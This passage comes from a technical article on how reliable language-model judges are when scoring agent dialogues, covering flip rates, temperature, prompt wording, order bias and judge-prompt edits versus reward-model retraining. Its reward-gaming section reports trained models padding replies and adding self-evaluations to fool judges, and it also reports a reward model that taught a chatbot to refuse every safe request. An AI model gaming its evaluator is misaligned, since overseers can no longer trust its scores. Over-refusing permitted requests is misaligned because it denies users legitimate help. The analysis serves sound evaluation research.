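Ratings vary from run to run too. On the 1–10 scale, repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single rating could easily be 1.2 points away from the judge's own average. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Averaging four ratings reduces the margin of error from 1.2 points to 0.6, and averaging nine reduces it to 0.4.

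### Why a majority vote took 11 runs

The usual remedy for random flips is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. To find out how many runs this needs, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 runs and checked how often a sample's majority verdict matched that of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time and three runs about 90%, but it took 11 runs to reach 95%.

Eleven is more than the average flip rate would suggest. If every task had a flip rate of 13.6%, three runs would be enough:

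$$0.864^3 + 3 \times 0.864^2 \times 0.136 \approx 0.95$$

The first term is the chance that all three runs give the judge's usual verdict, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Three runs fell short because the flips were concentrated in about half of the tasks. Fourteen tasks had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. The first group barely needs a vote, and a vote doesn't help much on the worst tasks in the second group. The table gives the chance that a majority vote returns the judge's less common verdict, assuming two possible verdicts and independent runs.

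| Flip rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 13.6% | 13.6% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Suppose a third of the airline's chats have a flip rate of 40% and the rest never flip. The average is 13.3%, almost the same as Yagubyan's, but a majority vote over three runs would still give the less common verdict on about 12% of all chats, and a vote over 11 runs would do so on about 8%. Yagubyan's tasks were less extreme, but the 15 less stable ones still needed 15 runs to reach a 90% match, and 50 runs weren't enough for 95%.

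Running the judge 11 times on every chat would therefore waste most of the money on chats whose verdict never flips. Running it three times and adding runs only when the verdicts differ costs less. The first three verdicts would differ 72% of the time for a chat with a flip rate of 40%, and 14% of the time for a chat with a flip rate of 5%. Yagubyan recommends a similar procedure, with 5 to 10 runs at first and 20 to 50 for borderline cases.

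For a compliance rule, though, a chat whose verdicts are still split after 11 runs should go to a person. More runs only show which verdict the judge gives more often, and that verdict may be wrong. If the judge fails the Friday chat in 60% of runs, the majority verdict over 1,000 runs will almost certainly be "fail", but the airline still won't have decided whether "You'll have it back by Friday" counts as promising a card refund. Once it has decided, it can add the sentence to the rubric as an example, which may stop the verdict from changing between runs.

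### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same verdict.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge's verdicts more consistent, but they can still change between runs. In Yagubyan's tests, it cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 tasks, and its verdicts on one of those were evenly split.

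The likely cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the additions. The difference affects which token the judge picks only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But if it makes the judge begin its explanation with "The agent promised" instead of "The agent suggested", that one word may change the rest of the explanation and the verdict. Yagubyan didn't test whether rounding causes the flips. Some of the remaining flips could come from the changing order of the answers, which temperature doesn't affect.

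In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) provide cleaner evidence because they sent exactly the same prompt twice. They tested 25 judges on four tasks, all but one of them at temperature 0. The two verdicts matched between 63% and 100% of the time, depending on the judge and the task. About a third of the judge-task combinations reached 99% or more. At the low end, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a summary the same 1–5 rating only about two-thirds of the time.

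The software used to run the model also affects how consistent its scores are. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, it repeated its ratings of summaries 99.8% of the time. Agreement dropped to 68.4% when they ran it through an agent harness, a program that manages the model's work. The harness sent the items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. A team should therefore measure repeat agreement in the same set-up it will use for real scoring.

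A lower temperature doesn't seem to make a judge more accurate, either. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on agents' tool calls, which a program also scored. Raising one judge's temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 or 1.0 changed its average agreement with the program by at most 0.6 percentage points. Individual verdicts may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

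Temperature 0 is still a sensible setting for routine scoring, but it can hide close calls. A judge that gives "fail" only a slightly higher probability than "pass" may return "fail" every time. While a team is developing its rubric, a few runs at a higher temperature are an easy way to find the chats that the rubric doesn't settle.

### Rewording the instruction

A judge should give the same verdict whether the question in the prompt is "Did the agent promise a card refund?" or "Did the agent tell the passenger to expect a card refund?" To test this, a team can run the first version twice and the second version once, because some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. Wording sensitivity is how much lower the agreement is between the two versions than between the two identical runs.

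JudgeSense measures it on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each item comes with two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. For example, one asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate", and both require a yes or no answer. The judge receives the first instruction twice and the second at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of repeats but on only 79.2% of items after rewording, a loss of 0.206.

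| Task | Possible answers | Average loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | yes or no | 0.057 |
| Choose the better of two replies | A or B | 0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 0.034 |

A loss of 0.034 means rewording changed about three more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same instruction did. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Models from the same company tend to behave alike, and after allowing for this, only the losses for coherence and factual correctness were clearly above that threshold. The 25 judges include no OpenAI models. The results also depend on the paired instructions having the same meaning. All the pairs are published, but nobody independent has checked them.

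Subtracting a judge's agreement after rewording from its repeat agreement can make an erratic judge look good. On coherence, Llama 3 8B's agreement fell from 100% on repeats to 66.8% after rewording, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points because its repeat agreement was just 67.0%, yet its agreement after rewording was 61.6%, lower than Llama's. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about wording when a judge's repeat agreement is below 90%, which ruled out 11 of their 98 results.

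Yagubyan reports that a second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The change in wording may not explain all of these, because the second prompt also told the judge to work step by step. The answers were also close in quality, so the majority verdict could sometimes differ by chance between two sets of 20 runs. Yagubyan didn't check this by running the same prompt another 20 times.

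Rewording can also affect whether the judge answers at all. On the relevance task, which uses medical passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet declined about a quarter of the requests, while most of the other judges declined none. A team that drops refusals from its results will tend to lose its most sensitive dialogues, so it should count refusals separately from verdicts and from answers that its code can't parse.

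The main remedy is to keep the text of the judge prompt unchanged and store its version with every score. After even a cosmetic edit, the team shouldn't compare new scores with old ones until it has run both versions on the same dialogues. A deliberate change to the rubric needs a different test, because some verdicts are supposed to change. Rewording the prompt can also help the team find unclear criteria while writing them. If the judge's verdict on the Friday chat depends on whether the prompt uses "promise" or "tell the passenger to expect", the airline needs to define what counts as a promise.

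### Are yes/no verdicts steadier?

JudgeSense found that rewording the prompt affected 1–5 ratings most, but this doesn't necessarily favour yes/no verdicts, because a five-point scale has more boundaries for a verdict to cross. Suppose one wording leaves a judge 90% sure that a summary is coherent, and another leaves it only 60% sure. On a yes/no scale the answer is "yes" both times, which hides the change. On a 1–5 scale the same change might move the rating from 5 to 4, which counts as a disagreement.

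Bellibatlu and colleagues checked how much this mattered by grouping the ratings into high (4 and 5) and low (1 to 3). The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, not far above the 0.057 for factual correctness. A different cutoff would have given a different result. Most of the original disagreements were also only one point apart.

So the losses on the other tasks may have been small because the judges were consistent, or because two possible answers were too few to reveal their uncertainty. The tasks also used different texts and asked about different qualities. A fair test would have the same judges score the same dialogues for the same quality on both scales.

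The case for yes/no items in a compliance rubric still holds. If the airline only needs to know whether the agent broke the refund rule, changes in the judge's confidence do no harm as long as the verdict stays the same. But a steady "pass" doesn't show that the judge was confident.

### Presentation order

The reversal test checks whether the order of the replies influences a pairwise judge. The judge compares A with B, then B with A. If it prefers A the first time, it should still prefer A when A comes second. Repeating the comparison in the same order can't detect this bias.

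Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the test on 13 models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different strength. In the hard set, all six came from the same model, as they would when a judge picks the best of several attempts by one agent. The table shows the share of pairs on which the judge contradicted itself after the reversal.

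| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between easy and hard pairs is likely to remain. Human judgments also reversed more often on the hard pairs (33.2%) than on the easy ones (14.5%). These rates aren't directly comparable with the models' rates, because a different person judged each order, so the human figures include disagreement between people.

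The models' figures also include random flips. If a judge has a flip rate of 15% on every pair and is unaffected by order, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 25%, of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on hard pairs could therefore be due entirely to noise. In a smaller test of 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B contradicted itself 76.2% of the time. Noise alone can't explain a rate that high, since even a judge choosing at random among A, B and a tie would contradict itself only 67% of the time.

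A team can separate position bias from random variation by running each order several times. If the reply shown first wins nearly every run in both orders, the judge is favoring the first position. If the same reply wins 60% of the runs in both orders, the judge has a weak preference for it and the rest of the variation is random.

Counting how often the first reply wins also shows whether a judge prefers one position overall. In JudgeSense, which presented every pair in both orders, the median judge chose the first reply 50.4% of the time. These judges had no general preference for the first reply, though some may have favoured the first position on certain pairs and the second on others. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 tasks and interprets this as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o mini had also written all the A answers, so it may have preferred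 its own work.

The remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same agent wins both times, and a tie otherwise. Randomising the order takes half as many judgements and stops one agent from benefiting overall, but it doesn't correct any individual verdict. The airline's compliance judge avoids the problem because it scores one chat at a time.

Feng and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They suspected that judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair, favoring detail in one comparison and brevity in the next. To test this, they had the model write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. This reduced reversals by 16.1% and the measure of circular and other inconsistent preferences by 11.0%. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from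 not fixing the criteria before the comparisons begin.

Individual verdicts vary far more than totals do. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole test ten times with each of two small judges, the overall reversal rate typically moved by less than 0.3 percentage points. A team that only wants an overall rate will usually gain more by judging more dialogues once than by judging the same ones repeatedly. Repeats are useful when something depends on a single verdict.

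### Changing the judge model

Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the same answer on 22 of the 29 tasks (kappa 0.51). Each judge's preference was its majority over 50 runs, which removes most of the random variation, so much of the disagreement must reflect a real difference between the models. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1 mini declared a tie where GPT-4o mini picked a winner.

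Agreement was far higher in *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 209 Chinese dialogues with 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 77,481 decisions about whether a reply met a requirement, with a kappa of 0.835. In one dialogue, a user complains about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for easy flowers for the home. One requirement is that the reply must not recommend lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

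A judge can check for lilies much more easily than it can choose between two good answers. Yagubyan's pairs were nearly tied, whereas Ye and colleagues settled the correct answer to each task in advance and discarded ambiguous tasks. Their questions were also more specific. "Which response is better?" doesn't specify how much accuracy, tone and length should count, so the weighting can vary between models. In Hy-MultiTurn, the judge receives one requirement at a time, with a note on which variations in wording are acceptable. Difficulty and specificity probably both matter, but the two tests also used different models, so there is no way to tell how much each contributes to the gap.

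Even specific questions don't always produce consistent scores. In AgentJudgeBench, six judges scored tool calls on four narrow criteria, such as whether the agent had chosen the right tools. They were given the correct answer, but their average kappa was only 0.42. The possible scores were 0, 0.5 and 1, and 94–97% of the disagreements involved a 0.5. The judges mostly agreed on which calls were completely right or wrong, but differed over how much credit to give partly correct ones. Splitting a criterion into two yes/no items would often avoid that decision.

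The prompt can also cause high agreement between judges. When Verma and colleagues took away the correct answer, the six judges agreed with each other on 92.6% of scores, up from 79.1%. The prompt for this version told them to give full marks by default, and they often did. On difficult tasks, most of them then matched the program's scores less closely.

Style may be where judge models differ most. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check 200 replies for whether an assistant was still following an earlier instruction. The three agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. Their disagreements were concentrated in replies that drifted slightly from an assigned style, as when a formal Victorian letter-writer starts to sound modern. Claude was a little more lenient about this and Gemini a little stricter. Some of the paper's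 figures contradict each other, so this is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a slight change in tone has no obvious point at which it becomes a failure, unless the rubric gives an example of a failure.

### Strict and lenient judges

Judges can agree on which system is better and still give very different scores. In Hy-MultiTurn, Qwen 3.6 scored replies 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the other two judges. For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest judges' scores were 8.7 points apart. But all three judges ranked the 22 systems in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of at least 0.98), and all put GPT-5.5 first. Zhu and Yuan's three judges produced identical rankings.

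A team choosing between two agents can therefore often ignore a judge's leniency, provided the same judge scores both. It should be more careful when the agents' scores are close. Overall scores in Hy-MultiTurn ranged from 39% to 77%, and over such a wide range the rank correlation can stay high even if systems with similar scores swap ranks.

Leniency matters much more when the score itself is the result. Suppose the airline's judge flags violations in 9% of refund chats, and the figure drops to 6% after the airline changes the judge model. The airline might conclude that its agent had improved, when the new judge is only more lenient. Before switching, it should run both judges on the same human-labelled chats and measure the new judge's misses and false alarms.

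A provider can also change which model a name refers to without the customer noticing. Where possible, the airline should request a specific model version and record it with each score. It can also rescore a fixed set of a few hundred chats every month. If the results shift by more than they do when the same chats are scored twice in a row, the judge has changed.

Published scores from a single judge need the same caution. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rate the safety and helpfulness of 15 models, including itself, from 1 to 5. They report that its scores were stable and consistent with human judgments, but an average of 4 from this judge doesn't mean the same as an average of 4 from another. Judges don't always favour models from their own family, though. Ye and colleagues looked for this bias and found a difference of only 0.4 percentage points, which could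 easily be chance.

### Several judges instead of one

Using a panel of models brings only small gains, although a panel should do better than any one model if the models make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues combined three strong judges and got a reversal rate of 24.5% on hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for the best single judge. With three weaker judges, the rate fell from 41.5% to 40.0%. In AgentJudgeBench, all six judges together matched the program's scores no better than the best judge did alone.

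A majority vote corrects an error only when most of the panel doesn't make it, and language models make many of the same errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli which found that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent information as two. The airline would pay for all nine, so much of the cost of such a panel would buy little extra information.

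Having the judges discuss the case is usually worse. Feng and colleagues had copies of one model debate in different roles, such as critic and scientist. With Qwen3-4B, reversals on easy pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. With a larger Qwen model, reversals fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard pairs but rose on easy ones.

A second judge is more useful for finding doubtful cases than for outvoting the first. The airline could run two models from different companies on each refund chat and have a person review the chats where they disagree. The airline would still need to check a sample of the chats where they agree, because both judges may have missed the same promise.

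### Tests and remedies

| Source of variation | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Send the same prompt many times and calculate the flip rate for each dialogue | Use temperature 0 and a majority vote; send dialogues that keep splitting to a person |
| Wording of the instruction | Reword it without changing the meaning, and subtract the disagreement found on plain repeats | Fix and version the prompt; define the terms that change the verdict |
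| Order of the replies | Judge each pair in both orders, several times | Count a win only if both orders agree |
| Criteria that shift between pairs | Look for circular preferences | Use one written rubric for every comparison |
| Choice of judge model | Have two models score the same dialogues, and calculate kappa for each criterion | Ask narrower questions; define or remove partial credit |
| Leniency | Compare average scores and rankings from different judges on the same dialogues | Keep one judge and version throughout a comparison; measure error rates again after a change |
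| Missing verdicts | Count refusals and unreadable answers separately | Send those dialogues to another judge or a person |

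## Editing the prompt compared with relabelling and retraining

Suppose hotels complain about repeat calls, and Fliggy bans its negotiation agent from offering any contact outside the call. Under its existing instructions, the agent must not connect with anyone on WeChat, but it should suggest calling back when a hotel hasn't set its price yet, so some replies that used to be correct now break the new rule.

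The scores given to the agent's replies have to reflect the ban. A reward model can learn the ban only from new preference data, whereas a language model judge needs a new line in its prompt.

### Changing the preference data

Zeng and colleagues trained their reward model on 6,632 preference examples from four sources:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Business experts, who collected cases from live calls | 252 |
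| Language experts | 3,178 |
| Human negotiators | 1,211 |
| Sample answers covering the whole procedure, which negotiators later turned into pairs | 1,991 |

To make these examples, annotators were instructed to decide whether the existing agent's reply needed improving and, if it did, to write a better one. In one published pair, a hotel has turned down a price of 83 yuan and asked whether it would make any profit. The rejected reply only proposes 90 yuan, while the preferred reply first says that of course there would be a profit and then proposes the same price.

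The pair doesn't record why the second reply is better. The published examples have broad categories, such as process compliance, but these don't show which replies offer to call back. Someone has to search for those offers, and a keyword search for "WeChat" or "call back" would miss "I'll check in with you tomorrow". A language model could find these offers, but it would need a prompt describing the ban, and writing that prompt is most of the work of writing a judge criterion.

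What happens to each pair then depends on which reply contains an offer:

| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Offers contact | Doesn't | Usually, write a new preferred reply |
| Offers contact | Offers contact | Write a reply without an offer and mark it as preferred |
| Doesn't | Offers contact | Keep the pair |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | Keep the pair, though it teaches nothing about the ban |

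In the first case, just swapping the labels can train the reward model to favour worse replies. Suppose a hotel says it hasn't set tomorrow's price. The preferred reply is "No problem, I'll call again tomorrow", and the rejected one is "Then set it to 100 yuan." With the labels swapped, the reward model would learn to favour an agent that ignores what the hotel has just said.

Deleting the pair isn't enough either, because the remaining data wouldn't teach the reward model to give call-backs a low score. The training data needs the right balance of pairs in which the main difference between the two replies is the offer of a call-back.

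*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI where the balance of training examples was wrong. Annotators rated chatbot replies to both safe and unsafe requests. The team trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train a chatbot, which then refused every safe request in their test. Only a third of the safe requests in the data came with a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training examples. The team had to add bad refusals by hand and train again. In the hotel data, too many pairs that penalise call-backs might similarly teach the reward model to penalise any friendly goodbye.

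Annotators can also introduce preferences that nobody asked for. In another of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would have been useless to people outside the US.

After retraining the reward model, the team has to test it on held-out pairs to check that it now prefers replies without an offer and that its other preferences haven't changed. Retraining can also shift the zero point of the model's scores, which in REPO would change the effect of every deduction the judge makes.

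### Adding a line to the judge prompt

For the judge, the team writes something like this:

> Deduct 20 if the agent offers or agrees to any contact after the call, such as calling back, texting or connecting on WeChat. The agent may ask who can approve the price.

The new line replaces the one about WeChat, so the judge doesn't deduct points twice for the same offer. The second sentence is there because the agent's instructions tell it to ask for the decision-maker's contact details if the representative can't approve a price. The team also has to delete the instruction to suggest calling back, or the agent will lose points for following it. Then someone checks the judge's verdicts on replies that people have labelled under the new rule.

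When the deployed agent keeps failing in the same way, Zeng and colleagues add what they call a "patch" and then continue training the agent. If code can catch the fault, such as the agent using the internal term "work order", the patch is a regular expression. Otherwise, they add concrete cases and a penalty to the judge prompt, for example for a call about several price changes in which the agent negotiates only one. The reward model remains the main source of the reward.

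### What the claim of speed rests on

Zeng and colleagues say this routine allows fast changes without relabelling, but they don't report timings for either route or what any single edit did to the agent. They base their claim on the fact that a judge removes the need to find and rewrite pairs and retrain the reward model. That is a good reason to expect changes to be faster with a judge, but it doesn't show by how much.

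Estimates from elsewhere are only a rough guide. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) write in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* that retraining a content moderation system at a large platform typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training. They didn't measure this, and their systems handle images and video as well as text. Mu and colleagues also found human data much slower to correct than prompts, partly because they had to audit the annotators' work every week and send out new instructions. But they still had to label 518 replies by hand and revise each prompt several times until it classified them accurately.

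Whether they edit the judge's prompt or fix the preference data, people have to decide what the ban covers, label replies for testing and train the agent further. If this shared work takes two weeks and fixing the data takes another two, using a judge halves the total time, but it saves very little if fixing the data takes only a day.

Relabelling and retraining may realistically take a day for a simple rule, because a language model can now write much of the data. For the ban on offers, it could add an offer to each of several hundred preferred replies that contain none, producing pairs that differ only in the offer. People would then check a sample.

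Ahmed and colleagues did something similar for misleading advertisements, using a model to write descriptions of misleading versions of acceptable advertisements. A classifier trained without any real violations came within 0.2% of the F1 score on violations of one trained on the full data. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. So prompts probably have a smaller speed advantage than they did when retraining always meant weeks of human labelling.

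### The agent doesn't change when the judge does

The edited judge applies the ban to the next reply it scores, and it can also rescore old calls. But the agent will keep offering to call back until someone changes it too. Editing the agent's instructions is the quickest fix, but it may not be enough if earlier training rewarded call-backs, so Zeng and colleagues continue reinforcement learning after each edit.

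Retraining corrects only the behaviour that comes up during it. If every practice call involves a hotel that has already set its price, the agent may never offer to call back, and the new penalty will have no effect. The team should therefore add calls in which the old instructions would have led the agent to offer to call back.

A scorer can also influence the agent without any training, by choosing among several drafts. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web to answer questions. Sparrow drafted eight replies and sent the one with the best combined score for quality and rule-following. People preferred its replies more often when they were selected this way. An edit to the scorer in such a system takes effect on the next turn, but writing and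 scoring eight replies every turn may be too slow for a phone call.

### Reward gaming

Each round of further training is also another opportunity for reward gaming. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) give a clear example in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A judge scored each prediction by comparing it with what the person actually said.

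Gandhi and colleagues first checked which qualities a judge could score, using 50 replies that people had rated. The strongest judge they tried was Claude Opus 4.5. Even after extensive work on the prompt, its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality (roughly, what the speaker is trying to do) and 0.35 for style. The correlations were above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. They therefore dropped intentionality and style and used the other two qualities as rewards.

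Claude was too expensive to use throughout training, so another copy of Qwen2.5-3B judged the dialogues. On 100 samples, its scores for the two remaining qualities correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. This is weak evidence that Qwen's scores agree with people's, because if Claude's correlation with people and Qwen's correlation with Claude are both 0.5, Qwen's correlation with people could still be zero or negative.

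The judge's score rose steadily during training, reaching about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that replied directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first. The table shows what happened to the predictions. The log-probability measures the probability the model assigned to the real reply, and values closer to zero are better. For the last column, two people compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones without knowing which was which. A win rate of 50% would mean they liked both equally.

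| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Predicting real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Training on the judge's score made the model worse. It learned to write very long replies, confirm details that nobody had questioned, ask needless questions, repeat earlier turns word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. These habits make sense given what the judge was scoring. If the real reply is "I'd love to, but I'm working on Friday", a long answer that covers several possibilities is more likely to include the relevant information than a short guess, and the two criteria didn't penalise the rest of the answer.

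Gandhi and colleagues tried to stop this with filters and a length-based reward. These prevented some of the tricks, but others replaced them. A team that patches its judge prompt after every failure could also find that new tricks replace the ones it blocks.

The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge would probably have reduced the gaming. The test was also hard for this kind of training because the replies had to sound like casual conversation, where a wordy, over-polite reply loses badly. Customers might tolerate such a reply from a support agent. Training with a judge can work, as Fliggy's agent improved with a judge as one of its three scorers. But this result shows that a rising judge score is not evidence that the agent is improving.

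*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cause with a simple formula:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

A judge model's score depends partly on the quality of the dialogue and partly on the model's bias, which might be a preference for long or flattering replies. An agent trained to raise that score learns to exploit the bias if doing so is easier than improving quality. Editing the prompt can remove a bias that the team has noticed, but with further training the agent may exploit one that the team hasn't.

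Narrow criteria don't prevent this. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites recent findings that models learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while their answers get worse overall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. The researchers in that study proposed extra criteria to counter this.

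Reward models can be gamed too, so gaming isn't a reason to prefer them. It is also harder to correct in a reward model, because someone has to work out what the model has learned to reward and then collect training examples that change this.

A team can watch for gaming during training by using a second judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family also scores the agent's replies every 20 training steps. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one is stricter. But if the training judge's average rises from 60 to 80 while the stronger judge's rises from 55 to 57, the agent is probably gaming the training judge. The method also leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the rubric keeps changing. That seems sensible for a long list of quality criteria, but a strict ban should probably stay in at every step.

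### Where prompts fall short

The ban on outside contact is easy to put into words, but other qualities aren't. Zeng and colleagues use the reward model to make their agent sound like a good human negotiator because they found this hard to describe fully in a judge prompt. For the pair about the 90-yuan offer, a criterion could require the agent to answer the hotel's question, but it would be much harder to describe the confident, slightly teasing tone of the preferred reply without also encouraging rudeness. Claude's style scores had a low correlation with people's, which suggests that more work on the prompt doesn't always solve this.

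Judges are also expensive to run at the scale of training. Gandhi and colleagues sampled 16 replies for each conversation and scored the two qualities in separate calls, so one pass through their 76,052 training examples would take about 2.4 million judgements. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that using a frontier model often costs cents per call. At one cent per call, that pass would cost about $24,000, whereas the airline could inspect 2,000 chats on three criteria for about $60.

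As a prompt grows, its rules are more likely to conflict with each other or with the agent's instructions. Fliggy's documents already conflict over call-backs. The agent's instructions recommend suggesting one when the hotel hasn't set a price. But Zeng and colleagues list promises to call back as outside the agent's job, and the question given to GPT-5 for evaluating the agents also describes them as out of scope. An agent that followed its instructions could therefore fail the evaluation. Similarly, the instructions tell the agent to ask for the decision-maker's contact details, while the judge prompt deducts 20 points for contacting third parties.

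Preference data can contain the same contradictions, but they are harder to see. If half of the relevant pairs favour call-backs and half don't, the reward model may learn to score replies with and without them about equally, and no one will notice. In a prompt, someone can find the two conflicting lines and decide which should take priority. Recording the failure that led to each penalty helps the team delete the penalty when the reason for it no longer applies.

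The most serious objection to relying on prompts is that trained scorers are often more accurate. In CompliBench, a small trained judge detected more violations than GPT-5. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the social media company Xiaohongshu tested what happens when the policy changes. They used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A new set of exemptions then changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts.

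One system was a language model prompted with the policy. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on labelled posts. The third used a library of 40,000 labelled posts, or precedents. It found the 16 precedents most similar to a new post, discarded any that weren't similar enough, and chose the label by a vote among the rest. Changing the policy in this system means changing the labels in the library. The table gives the share of posts that each system labelled correctly, averaged over the four risk levels.

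| System | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Library of precedents | 83.9% | 82.8% |

After the policy change, the fine-tuned model still scored almost 20 points higher than the prompted one. The prompted model lost fewer points, as supporters of prompts would expect, but it had started from a much lower score. Being able to update a judge easily is of little use if it then applies the new policy badly.

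The library of precedents did best, but it still requires relabelling. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of its 40,000 precedents needed a new label. The comparison also puts prompts at a disadvantage, because the posts often express hostility indirectly and the prompted model received no examples. An offer to call back is much easier to recognise, so for a ban like Fliggy's, a good prompted judge should come far closer to matching a trained one.

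### Trained scorers that read the rules

Several systems combine the accuracy of training with a standard that people can edit as text. An early example is the rule model for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. DeepMind wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular rule in conversation, then label whether it had. From these labels, the rule model learned to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a rule, given the dialogue and the rule's text.

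Giving the model the specific rule helped. On a set of 538 dialogues, part of which Glaese and colleagues kept for testing, the rule model detected whether the chatbot had broken any rule with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a general classifier trained on the same data. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant dialogue.) The gap was wider with half the training data, when the rule model reached 0.81 and the general classifier 0.69. People also agreed more about specific rules than about whether a dialogue was harmful in general (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for general harm).

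Someone could add a rule by giving the rule model new text, but labels would probably still matter. Training did little to stop Sparrow from breaking five of its rules, including those on medical advice and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they had collected less data on those rules, to protect the labellers.

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, from 2024, need much less human data. Mu and colleagues divided their policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula adds the results to the reward model's score:

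$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability that statement i is true and w_i is its weight. For the hotel agent, the new statement would be "offers contact after the call", with a weight of, say, −2. A reply that gets 1.0 from the reward model and has a 0.9 probability of containing an offer ends up with 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8. A duller reply that gets 0.4 and has a 0.05 probability of containing an offer ends up with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it ranks higher. The formula adds the penalty instead of scaling the reward model's score, so unlike the penalty in REPO, it doesn't depend on where that score has its zero.

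A program fits the weights to example replies, so nobody has to guess them. A language model writes replies of different quality for each request, and the policy determines how they should rank. The program then adjusts the weights until better replies score higher than worse ones by a clear margin. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each type of request. About 300 requests per category were enough.

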